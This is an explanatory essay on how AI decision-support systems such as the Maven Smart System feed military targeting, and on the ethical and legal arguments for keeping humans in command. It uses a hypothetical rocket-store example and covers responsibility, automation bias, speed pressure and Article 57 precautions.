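# Human control and judgement in military AI decision support

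## What does an AI decision support system do for a commander?

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information and offer assessments, target nominations or plans to a human decision-maker. Armed forces use them to search drone video, combine reports from many sensors into one picture, propose targets and compare ways of attacking them. The commander formally makes the decision, but soldiers, lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about how much of it the commander makes in practice.

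Decision support is older than AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace it to the 1970s, when programs used intricate decision trees that developers built by hand. These programs always return the same output for the same input, and a user can inspect their rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a simple formula. With machine learning, developers instead run large amounts of data through software that adjusts its internal parameters until its outputs fit. The resulting system can handle cases nobody could write a rule for, such as a truck half hidden under trees, but it is often hard to follow how it gets from input to output.

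A decision support system differs from an autonomous weapon system, which the International Committee of the Red Cross defines as a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt this definition. A decision support system produces a recommendation, meaning any output that proposes a judgement or an action, and nothing happens until somebody acts on it. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may turn out to be more influential. They keep the term "decision support" because it is widely used, but they distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role. They find many cases in which the software seems to weaken that role.

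### One target through the cycle

Targeting means using weapons or other capabilities on people or objects to reach an objective. Staffs do this in a repeating series of steps called the targeting cycle. They find a possible target, identify and track it, check it, approve it, attack it and assess the result. They can use software at every step.

Rockets fired from a valley with 2,000 buildings are hitting a town. The commander of a nearby force wants to find and destroy the stores that supply the launch crews. Ten of the buildings hold rockets, but nobody on the staff knows how many do.

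The system first fuses the data by pinning drone video, radar tracks, intercepted radio calls and old reports to places and times on one map. An image-recognition model then marks buildings that resemble known storage sites. Suppose ten of 2,000 buildings are real storage sites. If the model catches nine of them and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other 1,990 buildings, or about 40, the map shows about 49 marks, and fewer than one in five is right. The software produces the labels and their scores, but people decided beforehand where to point the drones and how high a score must be before a mark appears.

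The system then nominates targets by comparing the 49 marks with the other data, keeping the 12 that also show truck traffic at night and radio calls close by, and ranking them. A long shed at the edge of a village ranks first, with a score of 0.91. The score measures how well the shed fits a pattern. It cannot be read as a 91 per cent chance that the shed holds rockets unless somebody has checked such scores against what soldiers later found in the buildings.

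An analyst opens the entry for the shed and reviews the evidence that the software has linked to it, replaying the video and checking the dates on the reports. The analyst considers whether a farmer's trucks would have left the same traces at harvest time, then decides whether the label is right and whether to ask for missing evidence, such as video from another drone flight in daylight.

If the analyst accepts the nomination, the planning function lists ways to attack: artillery within four minutes, an aircraft within twelve, or an armed drone after dark. Each option includes an estimate of the damage, including the likely number of people in the houses nearby. The estimate is based on data about the weapon and assumptions about who is at home at that hour. A planner has to decide whether those assumptions hold in this village and whether the list is missing an option.

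A military lawyer then advises on whether the shed is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians rules out the attack. Software can also help by listing schools and clinics in the area or finding the relevant rule, but the lawyer still has to apply that rule to the shed. Stanley (2026) told a committee of Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that AI agents on the Pentagon's general-purpose platform were already giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict".

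The commander approves the file, refuses it or sends it back. Only the commander weighs whether destroying the shed serves the operation, which the score of 0.91 does not measure. After an attack, the drones return, the system sets the new images beside the old ones, and an analyst judges what the building held. Without the analyst's judgement, the force cannot learn whether its scores are accurate.

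### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the targeting and planning software that the data company Palantir builds for US forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones filmed far more than people could watch. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching video feeds for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers built models to alert the analysts when an object of interest appeared.

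The fullest public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. It takes six baseline functions from Palantir's own documentation:

- battlespace management, built on a live map that all users share
- target management
- AI-enabled planning and execution of attacks
- computer-vision detections, which appear as yellow boxes on satellite or drone images
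- machine-assisted disclosure, which speeds the release of intelligence to allies
- generative AI, meaning tools built on language models

The version used by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Users confirm or correct the labels the models attach. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect, all on one screen. Stanley has said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those handovers were slow, but each gave another person a chance to look at the detection.

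Maven has spread quickly. Its user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Stanley says it has users at every level from deployed troops to the President. In March, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of September. A wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and by late November the Coast Guard was also pursuing the software (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The U.S. Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course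 for the soldiers who will operate Maven.

The official figures on speed need careful reading. In his testimony, Stanley describes targeting timelines falling "from days into seconds" on one page and the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East falling "from weeks to hours" on the next. These may be different steps of the cycle, but he defines neither measure. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The published figures cover targets, staff and time but not wrong nominations, so they support the claim about speed but do not settle the claim about quality.

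The newest layer consists of large language models, which are general-purpose models trained on very broad collections of text. They can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans. Maven's users reach them through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool works on documents that the user uploads, another provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that supplies its image models, has said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the same agency estimated that they gave a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no method for this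 estimate has been published.

Maven first ran on Anthropic's Claude, but its model changed during 2026. The Pentagon demanded terms that would allow any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that users now had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting later that month, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Palantir's technology chief said that the replacement had had no operational impact, as Stan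 (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. To show that the change went well, Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, but neither remark shows whether the new models are accurate. An officer who learned in spring where Claude tended to go wrong has to learn this again for its successors.

### Different software, different faults

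Maven combines several kinds of software that fail in different ways. Wood and colleagues base their argument on such differences. They argue that "AI" covers so many systems that a criticism of one often does not apply to another, so critics should name the system and the task they have in mind. Information about the shed in the valley passes through at least four kinds of software.

| Kind of software | What it produces for the shed | A typical error | How a person could notice |
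|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | A box and a label on a picture | Farm machinery under a tarpaulin looks like a launcher | Look at the picture |
| Data fusion | One record that joins video, radio calls and reports | The record ties fresh video to a report that is years old | Trace each item to its source and date |
| Plan generation | Ranked ways to attack, with damage estimates | The estimate assumes empty houses | Question the assumptions |
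| Language-model assistant | A summary or an answer in prose | A fluent sentence has no report behind it | Open the reports |

Wood and colleagues make the same point with commercial products. Clearview AI sells face recognition, so bias based on appearance is an obvious worry. Primer sells software that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted speech. Appearance hardly matters for this software, but a model trained on too little of a dialect could classify a harmless local expression as suspicious.

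They also distinguish software that processes intelligence, which takes over analytical work, from software that nominates targets, which may take over part of the choice of "who might live or die". They concede that both may make the same mistake. A model that mistakes a tractor for a launcher is equally wrong whether its output reads "launcher" or "strike this launcher", but the second output is more dangerous because of what people do with it.

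Their advice is harder to follow with a product like Maven, where the output of one function is the input of the next. A wrong label on the shed enters the fused record, then the damage estimate, then the summary. Knowing the kinds of error helps an engineer find the fault afterwards, but the summary the commander reads may already combine four of them.

### Controlling a system and judging its advice

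Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the process cannot continue until a person approves, as in the attack on the shed. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can step in, as with an air-defence gun that fires at incoming rockets unless its operator stops it. A human in command sets the purpose and limits of the system's use, can overrule or stop it, and answers for the result. In the valley, this person would, for example, decide that the system may nominate buildings but never people, and set the minimum score.

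A person can be in the loop without being in command, as when a duty officer approves whatever arrives on the screen and has no say over the threshold, the sensors or the time available for checking. Many governments and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", the demand that human involvement in the use of force be more than a formality, though they disagree about what it requires.

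Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons, where control largely means the power to direct a machine and to stop it. If the commander ignores the entry for the shed, nothing happens, so in that sense control over a decision support system is complete and takes no effort. But that control does not help with the commander's actual problem, judging whether the recommendation is right. This requires time, competence and some evidence that did not come from the system. It also requires resisting automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice when other evidence should have led one to reject it.

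Wood and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons raise less concern than decision support systems about people offloading their decisions. When a missile picks out one ship in a group, people have already made the main choices, and the remaining question is mostly whether the missile works reliably. A nomination list, by contrast, influences the person while they are deciding. The argument is convincing for weapons with narrow tasks but weaker for a weapon that receives only a broad goal and plans its own attack. Wood and colleagues accept that such weapons bring serious risks of their own.

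### What the commander does not see

By the time the commander sees the shed, the system has cut 2,000 buildings to 49, then to 12, and ranked the shed first. The first cut removed the real store that the image model missed. The commander can refuse every nomination and still never hear of that building. Suppose the second cut removed two more real stores because their crews carried rockets in by hand, leaving no truck traffic to detect. Seven of the 12 buildings on the list would then be real stores.

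The system also narrows the options the commander sees, since all three on the screen are attacks. The commander could instead watch the shed for another day, send a patrol to look inside, or leave it alone and follow the trucks to a bigger store. These choices are still allowed, but someone has to think of them without the system's help, while an artillery strike in four minutes is already on the screen.

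The wording of a system's output can affect a commander's decision. Psychologists have known since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work in the early 1980s that people choose differently between the same options when the description changes. This is called the framing effect. A screen might tell the commander that seven of the 12 buildings on the list hold rockets, or that five of the 12 are civilian barns. Both statements are true, but they could lead to different decisions. Wood and colleagues warn that presentation can lead people to take a system's assessment for granted even when the decision is formally theirs alone.

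Human staffs have always narrowed the choice too. No commander looked at 2,000 buildings, and before Maven some drone footage went unwatched. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. An AI system should therefore be compared with the human staff that would otherwise do the filtering. Staff officers differ in what they overlook, and a commander can ask one of them why a building is missing from the list. A shared model applies the same threshold everywhere, so every headquarters that uses it will tend to miss the same kind of building.

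People can fix part of the problem by changing the system's settings. A display can include near misses, or list "wait and watch" among the options. A commander can also have the threshold lowered, but this adds false marks for analysts to check. Suppose a lower threshold lets the image model find all ten stores in the valley but raises its false marks from 2 to 10 per cent of the other buildings. The map then shows 209 marks instead of 49, of which about one in twenty is right, and the same analysts have to check them all.

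## Why should a human command such a system?

Choosing between 49 marks and 209 means weighing the risk that a missed store leads to deaths in the town against the risk that a wrongly marked barn leads to deaths in the village. Many soldiers, lawyers and philosophers think that a person should make such choices and command the system that depends on them. They give four main reasons: someone must answer for the deaths, the choice takes judgement, armed forces act on behalf of a public, and people can correct a system's mistakes. Philosophers developed much of this reasoning for autonomous weapons, so it needs some adjustment for software that only advises.

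### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked whom a court should try. His argument has this structure:

1. A method of fighting is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for this attack. They may have warned the buyer that the system could pick wrong targets, and a system that learns will make choices they could not predict.
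3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that respect requires a person to be answerable when an army kills. An army that kills with nobody answerable treats its enemies "like vermin", he writes, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable.

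Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem in the short to medium term. But he thinks a version of it returns when the person relies on an AI for crucial facts. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons for friend and foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot should be held responsible for the attack. The commander who approves the strike on the shed is in a similar position, since the label, the fused record and the damage estimate all came from software.

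Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that deploying autonomous weapons leaves nobody responsible. Sparrow had compared these weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are too young to be blamed. Simpson and Müller reply that the blame for killings by children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted in central Africa clearly lies with its leader, Joseph Kony, and the lieutenants who helped to arm them. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who cannot yet use it properly is negligence, and the negligent person is responsible for the outcome. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues more simply that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could have left it off.

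Simpson and Müller also borrow an idea from engineering, the tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability that a system must meet. If a bridge meant to carry five-ton vehicles collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money. Setting the minimum score for target nominations similarly requires somebody to decide how many wrong nominations are acceptable. For Simpson and Müller, the crucial moral question is whether the resulting risk falls fairly on the people who have to bear it.

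These replies weaken Sparrow's conclusion more than the case for human command. If the people who deploy a system answer for it, someone must have decided to deploy it, accepted its error rate and kept the power to withdraw it. Some armed forces have adopted this principle as policy. Australia requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each AI-enabled function and does not let accountability pass to a technology, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But none of this shows that a person must approve every attack.

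A further difficulty is that a commander who authorises an attack long before it happens can disclaim knowledge of what the system then did, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out. This excuse is weak for the commander who approves the strike on the shed minutes before it happens. It is stronger for the officer who fixed the minimum score months earlier and had never heard of the shed.

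### Judgement

Suppose the software estimates that attacking the shed would kill three people in the nearby houses and stop forty rockets. Even if both numbers are right, they do not settle whether three deaths are too many. The argument from judgement is that deciding on an attack requires weighing lives against military gain, and that a person who understands the situation should do the weighing because data about the lives and the gain do not determine how much each should count. A system can apply a weighting only if somebody supplied it or the system learned it from past decisions.

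*Controlling Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, holds that AI should complement human judgement and never replace it. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, takes the same view. It describes judgement as interpreting context, questioning assumptions, and balancing military necessity against legal and humanitarian obligations. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* gives a moral reason for human control. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sparrow argues that letting a machine choose whom to kill fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, though he thought the other objections he reviewed left room for autonomous weapons in some constrained roles.

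The premises establish that the values must come from people, but not when people must supply them. A general could decide a year in advance how many expected civilian deaths would rule out an attack on a rocket store, and the software could apply that limit everywhere. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes something like this already happening, with "elements of judgment" moving deeper into the system.

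The case for judging on the spot therefore rests on context. The commander may know that a local truce begins tomorrow, or that families moved back into the houses last night. If nobody anticipated these facts when setting the limit, only a person looking at this attack can take them into account. This is a good reason to want a person there, if that person has the facts and time to consider them. CIGI warns that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgement risks becoming a procedure.

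### Legitimacy

Soldiers may kill where private citizens may not because the public has authorised them through its laws and government. This authority passes down a chain of command in which each person answers to the one above. Software cannot hold a place in this chain because nobody can court-martial it, dismiss it or question it before a parliament. The authority to attack must therefore pass through people.

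A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, argues that the legitimacy of "every strike, every detention, every act under arms" comes from the Australian people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) identifies a broader claim in the debate over decision support, that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. One person need not control everything, however. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) observes that armed forces assign responsibility through command rather than direct control. A colonel, for example, is responsible for a battalion without directly controlling each soldier's actions.

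A scene in The Cove's article shows how weak the connection to the public can become. At 2.47 am, an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours building the file. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty seconds for the legal officer's advice. An Australian officer makes the decision, so the chain of command is formally intact, but nearly everything that officer knows about the target comes from people and software that are not accountable to the Australian public.

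The argument from legitimacy is also limited, because a parliament could pass a law that allows automated attacks, and their authority would then come from the public in the usual way. Legitimacy rules out machines that act without authorisation, but whether it rules out more depends partly on what people are willing to authorise.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

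| Use of AI | Lowest average | United States | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.22 | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 (UK) | 5.15 | 5.47 (China) |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 (UK) | 4.99 | 5.52 (China) |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 (UK) | 4.85 | 5.41 (China) |
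| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 (UK) | 4.83 | 5.40 (China) |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 (UK) | 4.31 | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

The fully autonomous system came last in every country, but only the British average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Respondents also strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. These results seem to conflict. In Taiwan, average agreement with this principle was 5.71, yet a system that violates it averaged 5.06. The fully autonomous system in the question was defensive, however, and an offensive one might have scored lower.

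The best predictor of support for military uses of AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on the scale measuring that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the combined score for the six uses, though it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system.

The averages probably overstate support a little, because they leave out people who rated none of the six uses. In France, 28.5 per cent chose "cannot assess" throughout, and across the countries, people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to do so. The survey also did not ask how much power the human should keep when software suggests targets. It is evidence of what people in these countries found acceptable in 2026, but not of whether human control works or is morally required.

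### Correctability

Another reason for human command is that a person can notice and correct an error, either in one recommendation before it takes effect or in the system afterwards. This argument depends most on evidence, because the power to correct is worth having only if people use it well. The other reasons would hold even if human review never improved a decision, since someone would still have to answer for the deaths, weigh the harm and act for the public.

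Of the 12 nominated buildings in the valley, seven are rocket stores and five are barns. If an analyst removes four barns and one store, the list is much better, with six stores and one barn. Removing one barn and three stores would leave four of each, which is worse than the original list. People can trust a machine too much or too little. In experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, described in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion (rejecting sound advice because a machine gave it), although they had reason to fear automation bias.

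### The white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks armed forces have put human control in the wrong place. In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In combat, time is short, information is incomplete and mistakes are often irreversible.

Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which may carry explosives or a family. They look for clues in how it moves, when it appears and how close it comes to known threats. He argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition while tired and under stress, the power to override the system is a poor basis for a decision about lives.

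Any policy towards white vans will make two kinds of error. It will let some hostile vans go, and it will lead to attacks on some harmless ones. Reducing one error increases the other unless the evidence improves. A standard formula from decision theory shows what has to be settled. Let *p* be the probability that a van is hostile, *M* the harm from letting a hostile van go, and *C* the harm from attacking a civilian one. Attacking has the lower expected harm when

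*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

An officer who thinks a wrong attack is nine times worse than a missed threat should attack only if *p* is above 0.9. An officer who thinks it is four times worse should attack if *p* is above 0.8. If *p* is 0.85 for a van, the second officer will attack it and the first will not, even though they agree on every fact. Santoro concludes that this balance should be decided in advance, not by individual operators in the field, and should reflect doctrine, the rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability.

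One objection is that war is too varied for any set of training data to cover the next engagement. Santoro answers that novelty is a problem for people too. He asks why one person under extreme pressure would do better in a situation that a model trained on extensive operational data cannot handle. He thinks rules agreed in advance matter most in unfamiliar cases, because individual intuition is most likely to fail then.

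Santoro would still have people set the system's limits beforehand. Operators would watch its overall performance and step in if its pattern of attacks drifted or its outputs looked wrong. He rejects relying on an operator who has seconds to decide and knows no more than the system does.

His argument is hard to fault under those conditions, but they often do not hold for decision support. The shed will probably still be there tomorrow, so an analyst has time to get information that the system lacks, by asking for another drone flight or telephoning someone who knows the village.

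His answer to the objection from novelty is also incomplete. A person may recognise that something is strange and wait or ask for help, whereas a model may give an unfamiliar object a high score. The behaviour of trained systems outside the conditions of their training data is "not reliably predictable", as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts it. Engineers can build in a warning for unfamiliar cases, but somebody has to respond to it.

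Control by design is a form of human control, because the person who sets the threshold exercises judgement about lives, usually with more time and better advice than an officer in the field. That person can decide how bad a wrong attack is compared with a missed threat, but cannot know whether the driver of a particular van is taking someone to hospital. It is therefore sensible to set the balance in advance and leave room for a person to bring in facts about the case. People also have to revisit the balance throughout the system's service, because updates and new enemy tactics change how the system performs.

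Monitoring for drift has a particular weakness when mistakes kill people, because confirming that the error rate has risen can require more attacks. Suppose a force accepts wrong targets in 5 per cent of strikes and the true rate rises to 15 per cent. The expected number of wrong targets in 20 strikes rises from one to three, but three or more would occur about one time in thirteen even at the old rate. A careful monitor might therefore want to see more strikes before raising the alarm. Odd outputs may give an earlier warning, but not if the system's errors look ordinary.

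Santoro's proposal also depends on thorough testing before use, and the Pentagon has been pushing to shorten that testing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Pete Hegseth, the department's head, naming test and evaluation among the barriers that "we are blowing up". A special team can waive requirements not set by statute. If control moves from the operator to the design while testing of the design gets weaker, there is less control overall.

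### Speed

The argument from speed is that the side that decides sooner has an advantage, and every human check takes time, so a force that insists on human checks will lose to one that does not. Sparrow described this pressure in 2007, although he opposed weapons that operate without human oversight. He expected air combat to leave too little time for human decisions, and thought that once one country fielded such weapons, all others would have a strong incentive to do the same.

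The argument from speed holds for some tasks, such as defending a base against incoming rockets, when a gun crew has only seconds. But it does not apply to every target on a commander's list, and decision support may even create time for checking. If software assembles the file on the shed in ten minutes instead of five hours, the commander can spend an hour questioning it and still decide much sooner than before. The people who run the headquarters choose whether the commander gets that hour.

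Officials who praise speed often mean speed of adoption, which is different from speed of decision. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth declares that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The memo is about getting AI into service quickly, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* shows. A force could adopt new software within weeks and still give its officers plenty of time to review each target.

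Fast software can narrow a commander's options. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI highlights one building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. Choosing quickly between attacking that building and doing nothing helps little if the right target is a different building.

### Deferring to a more accurate machine

If a system makes fewer mistakes than people do, overruling it may kill civilians who would otherwise have lived. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, takes this seriously but insists that responsibility must stay with humans. A commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", meaning some moral guilt that remains even when someone acts for defensible reasons. On this view, the commander must also answer for keeping a less accurate human process.

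A system's greater accuracy is a reason for people always to defer to it only if they cannot tell when it is wrong. Suppose a system judges 95 buildings in 100 correctly and officers working alone judge 90 correctly. Officers who always defer will get 95 right, but they may get 97 if they overrule the system only when they have good evidence that it lacks, such as last night's report from a patrol. On accuracy alone, officers should therefore normally defer, except when they have such evidence.

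An average can also hide large differences between places. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time across a region may do much worse in a valley where farmers store machinery in long sheds. Accuracy concerns facts, such as whether a shed holds rockets. Even a system that was always right about this would not settle whether destroying the rockets justified three civilian deaths.

The premise that Maven is more accurate than human staff is also unproven without figures on its wrong nominations. If a force had good evidence that a system recognised rocket stores better than its staff, a commander could order the staff to follow it on that question. The commander would be delegating a task, as commanders do with human specialists, and would still be accountable for the order.

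### The moral crumple zone

A strong objection to keeping a human in the process is that the human may be blamed unfairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had only limited control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

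Memex 1.1's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on her work, gives three examples: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Cove's commander could easily become a fourth. If the strike at 2.47 had hit a family, the record would have shown that an officer had authorised it, but it would have been much harder to show what anyone could have learned in ninety seconds about sixteen hours of another country's intelligence work.

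One objection to the argument from responsibility is that a human put in the process to answer for the deaths may take the blame without having been able to prevent them. *Meaningful human command* (2023) lists three usual conditions for moral responsibility: agency over one's decisions, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act on one's intentions. It argues that people who lose all three because of their diminished role in a decision system are not responsible for the outcome. Sparrow likewise warned that blaming commanders for a machine's choices could be a grave injustice to them.

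This is a strong case against putting a human in the loop for show, but a weaker one against putting a human in command. A commander who can change the threshold, demand more evidence, allow more time or suspend the system has real control over the result and can fairly be held responsible for it. Others should be held responsible for their own part. Santoro proposes extending the distinctions that military justice already makes between mistake, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. An engineer who hid a known fault would then bear more blame than an officer who trusted the software in good faith.

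However, armed forces have a motive to leave things as they are. Blaming a duty officer is easier than withdrawing a widely used system, and it protects the senior officials who chose the system. The article on The Cove includes a reminder to commanders: "You can say no." An officer can rely on that only if superiors accept a refusal when the evidence is weak, even if the target later turns out to have been real.

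## What do law and military policy require of the human?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires the people who plan and decide attacks to check what they are attacking. An officer who refuses a weak target nomination can cite this duty. The law's main treaties do not mention AI. Governments have written separate policies on military AI, but the most detailed rules concern weapons, and much of what they have agreed about AI advice is not legally binding.

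### Duties of the people who plan attacks

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A shed full of rockets, for example, qualifies. If the staff are in doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, they must presume that it is civilian.

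Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule doesn't specify how much military advantage justifies a given amount of civilian harm.

The duty to take precautions bears most directly on machine advice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. The core duties still bind both states as customary law, meaning rules that arise from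 what states do and accept as legally required, though the United States has disputed some details.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A second drone flight over the shed is feasible if a drone is free and the rockets are staying where they are, but it may not be if a crew has started loading a launcher. The time that software saves makes room for checks that used to be impracticable.

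Headquarters can also use the saved time to attack more targets. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time, as when a missile is already in the air, from an induced shortage, which superiors create by making people keep pace with the machine. The distinction matters for Article 57 because a force that had no military need to hurry and could have given an analyst another hour will find it hard to argue that a further check was not feasible.

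The officer who set the minimum score months earlier is a harder case, because that officer planned no particular attack. The first paragraph of Article 57 is broader and requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Lawyers can more easily apply that duty to a person who sets minimum scores for a whole region.

### The reasonable commander

The law judges commanders on the information available to them at the time, not on what investigators learn afterwards. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic emptied and burned much of northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge, because the danger could honestly have seemed real on the information he had. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia made the test for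 proportionality more objective by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard.

A commander can meet the standard while relying on a machine, just as with a scout or a radar, if there are good grounds for trusting it on the question at hand. Suppose the force has compared earlier nominations in the valley with what soldiers later found, and only seven in 12 were right. A commander who knows this cannot reasonably attack the shed on the nomination alone, and doing so would be a failure to verify the target if the shed turned out to be a barn. If the commander had seen only the score of 0.91, it may have been reasonable to think the evidence was strong, and the same attack may have been an excusable mistake.

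An army that keeps error rates from its commanders therefore makes them harder to blame. Article 57 partly closes this gap by covering those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them. Staff who knew the error rate and left it out of the file could be in breach even if the commander was not. A breach is harder to show if the army never measured the rate, since nobody withheld anything. The best argument against such an army is that measuring the rate was itself a feasible precaution.

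The standard may also shift as practice shifts. If most headquarters come to approve nominations after a quick look, a defendant can argue that reasonable commanders do the same. Judges could answer that a careless practice is unreasonable even when it is common, but they would need evidence that more careful checking was practicable. A commander could also fail to meet the standard by ignoring an available system with a proven record of reducing harm to civilians.

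Amoroso and colleagues apply the law to press reports about Israel's targeting in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that officers approved some AI-generated targets in about 20 seconds, and that the system was known to be wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this practice breached the duty of precautions. They add that a state which knows the error rate accepts "the virtual certainty" of hitting people it may not attack, and so also breaches the principles of distinction and proportionality.

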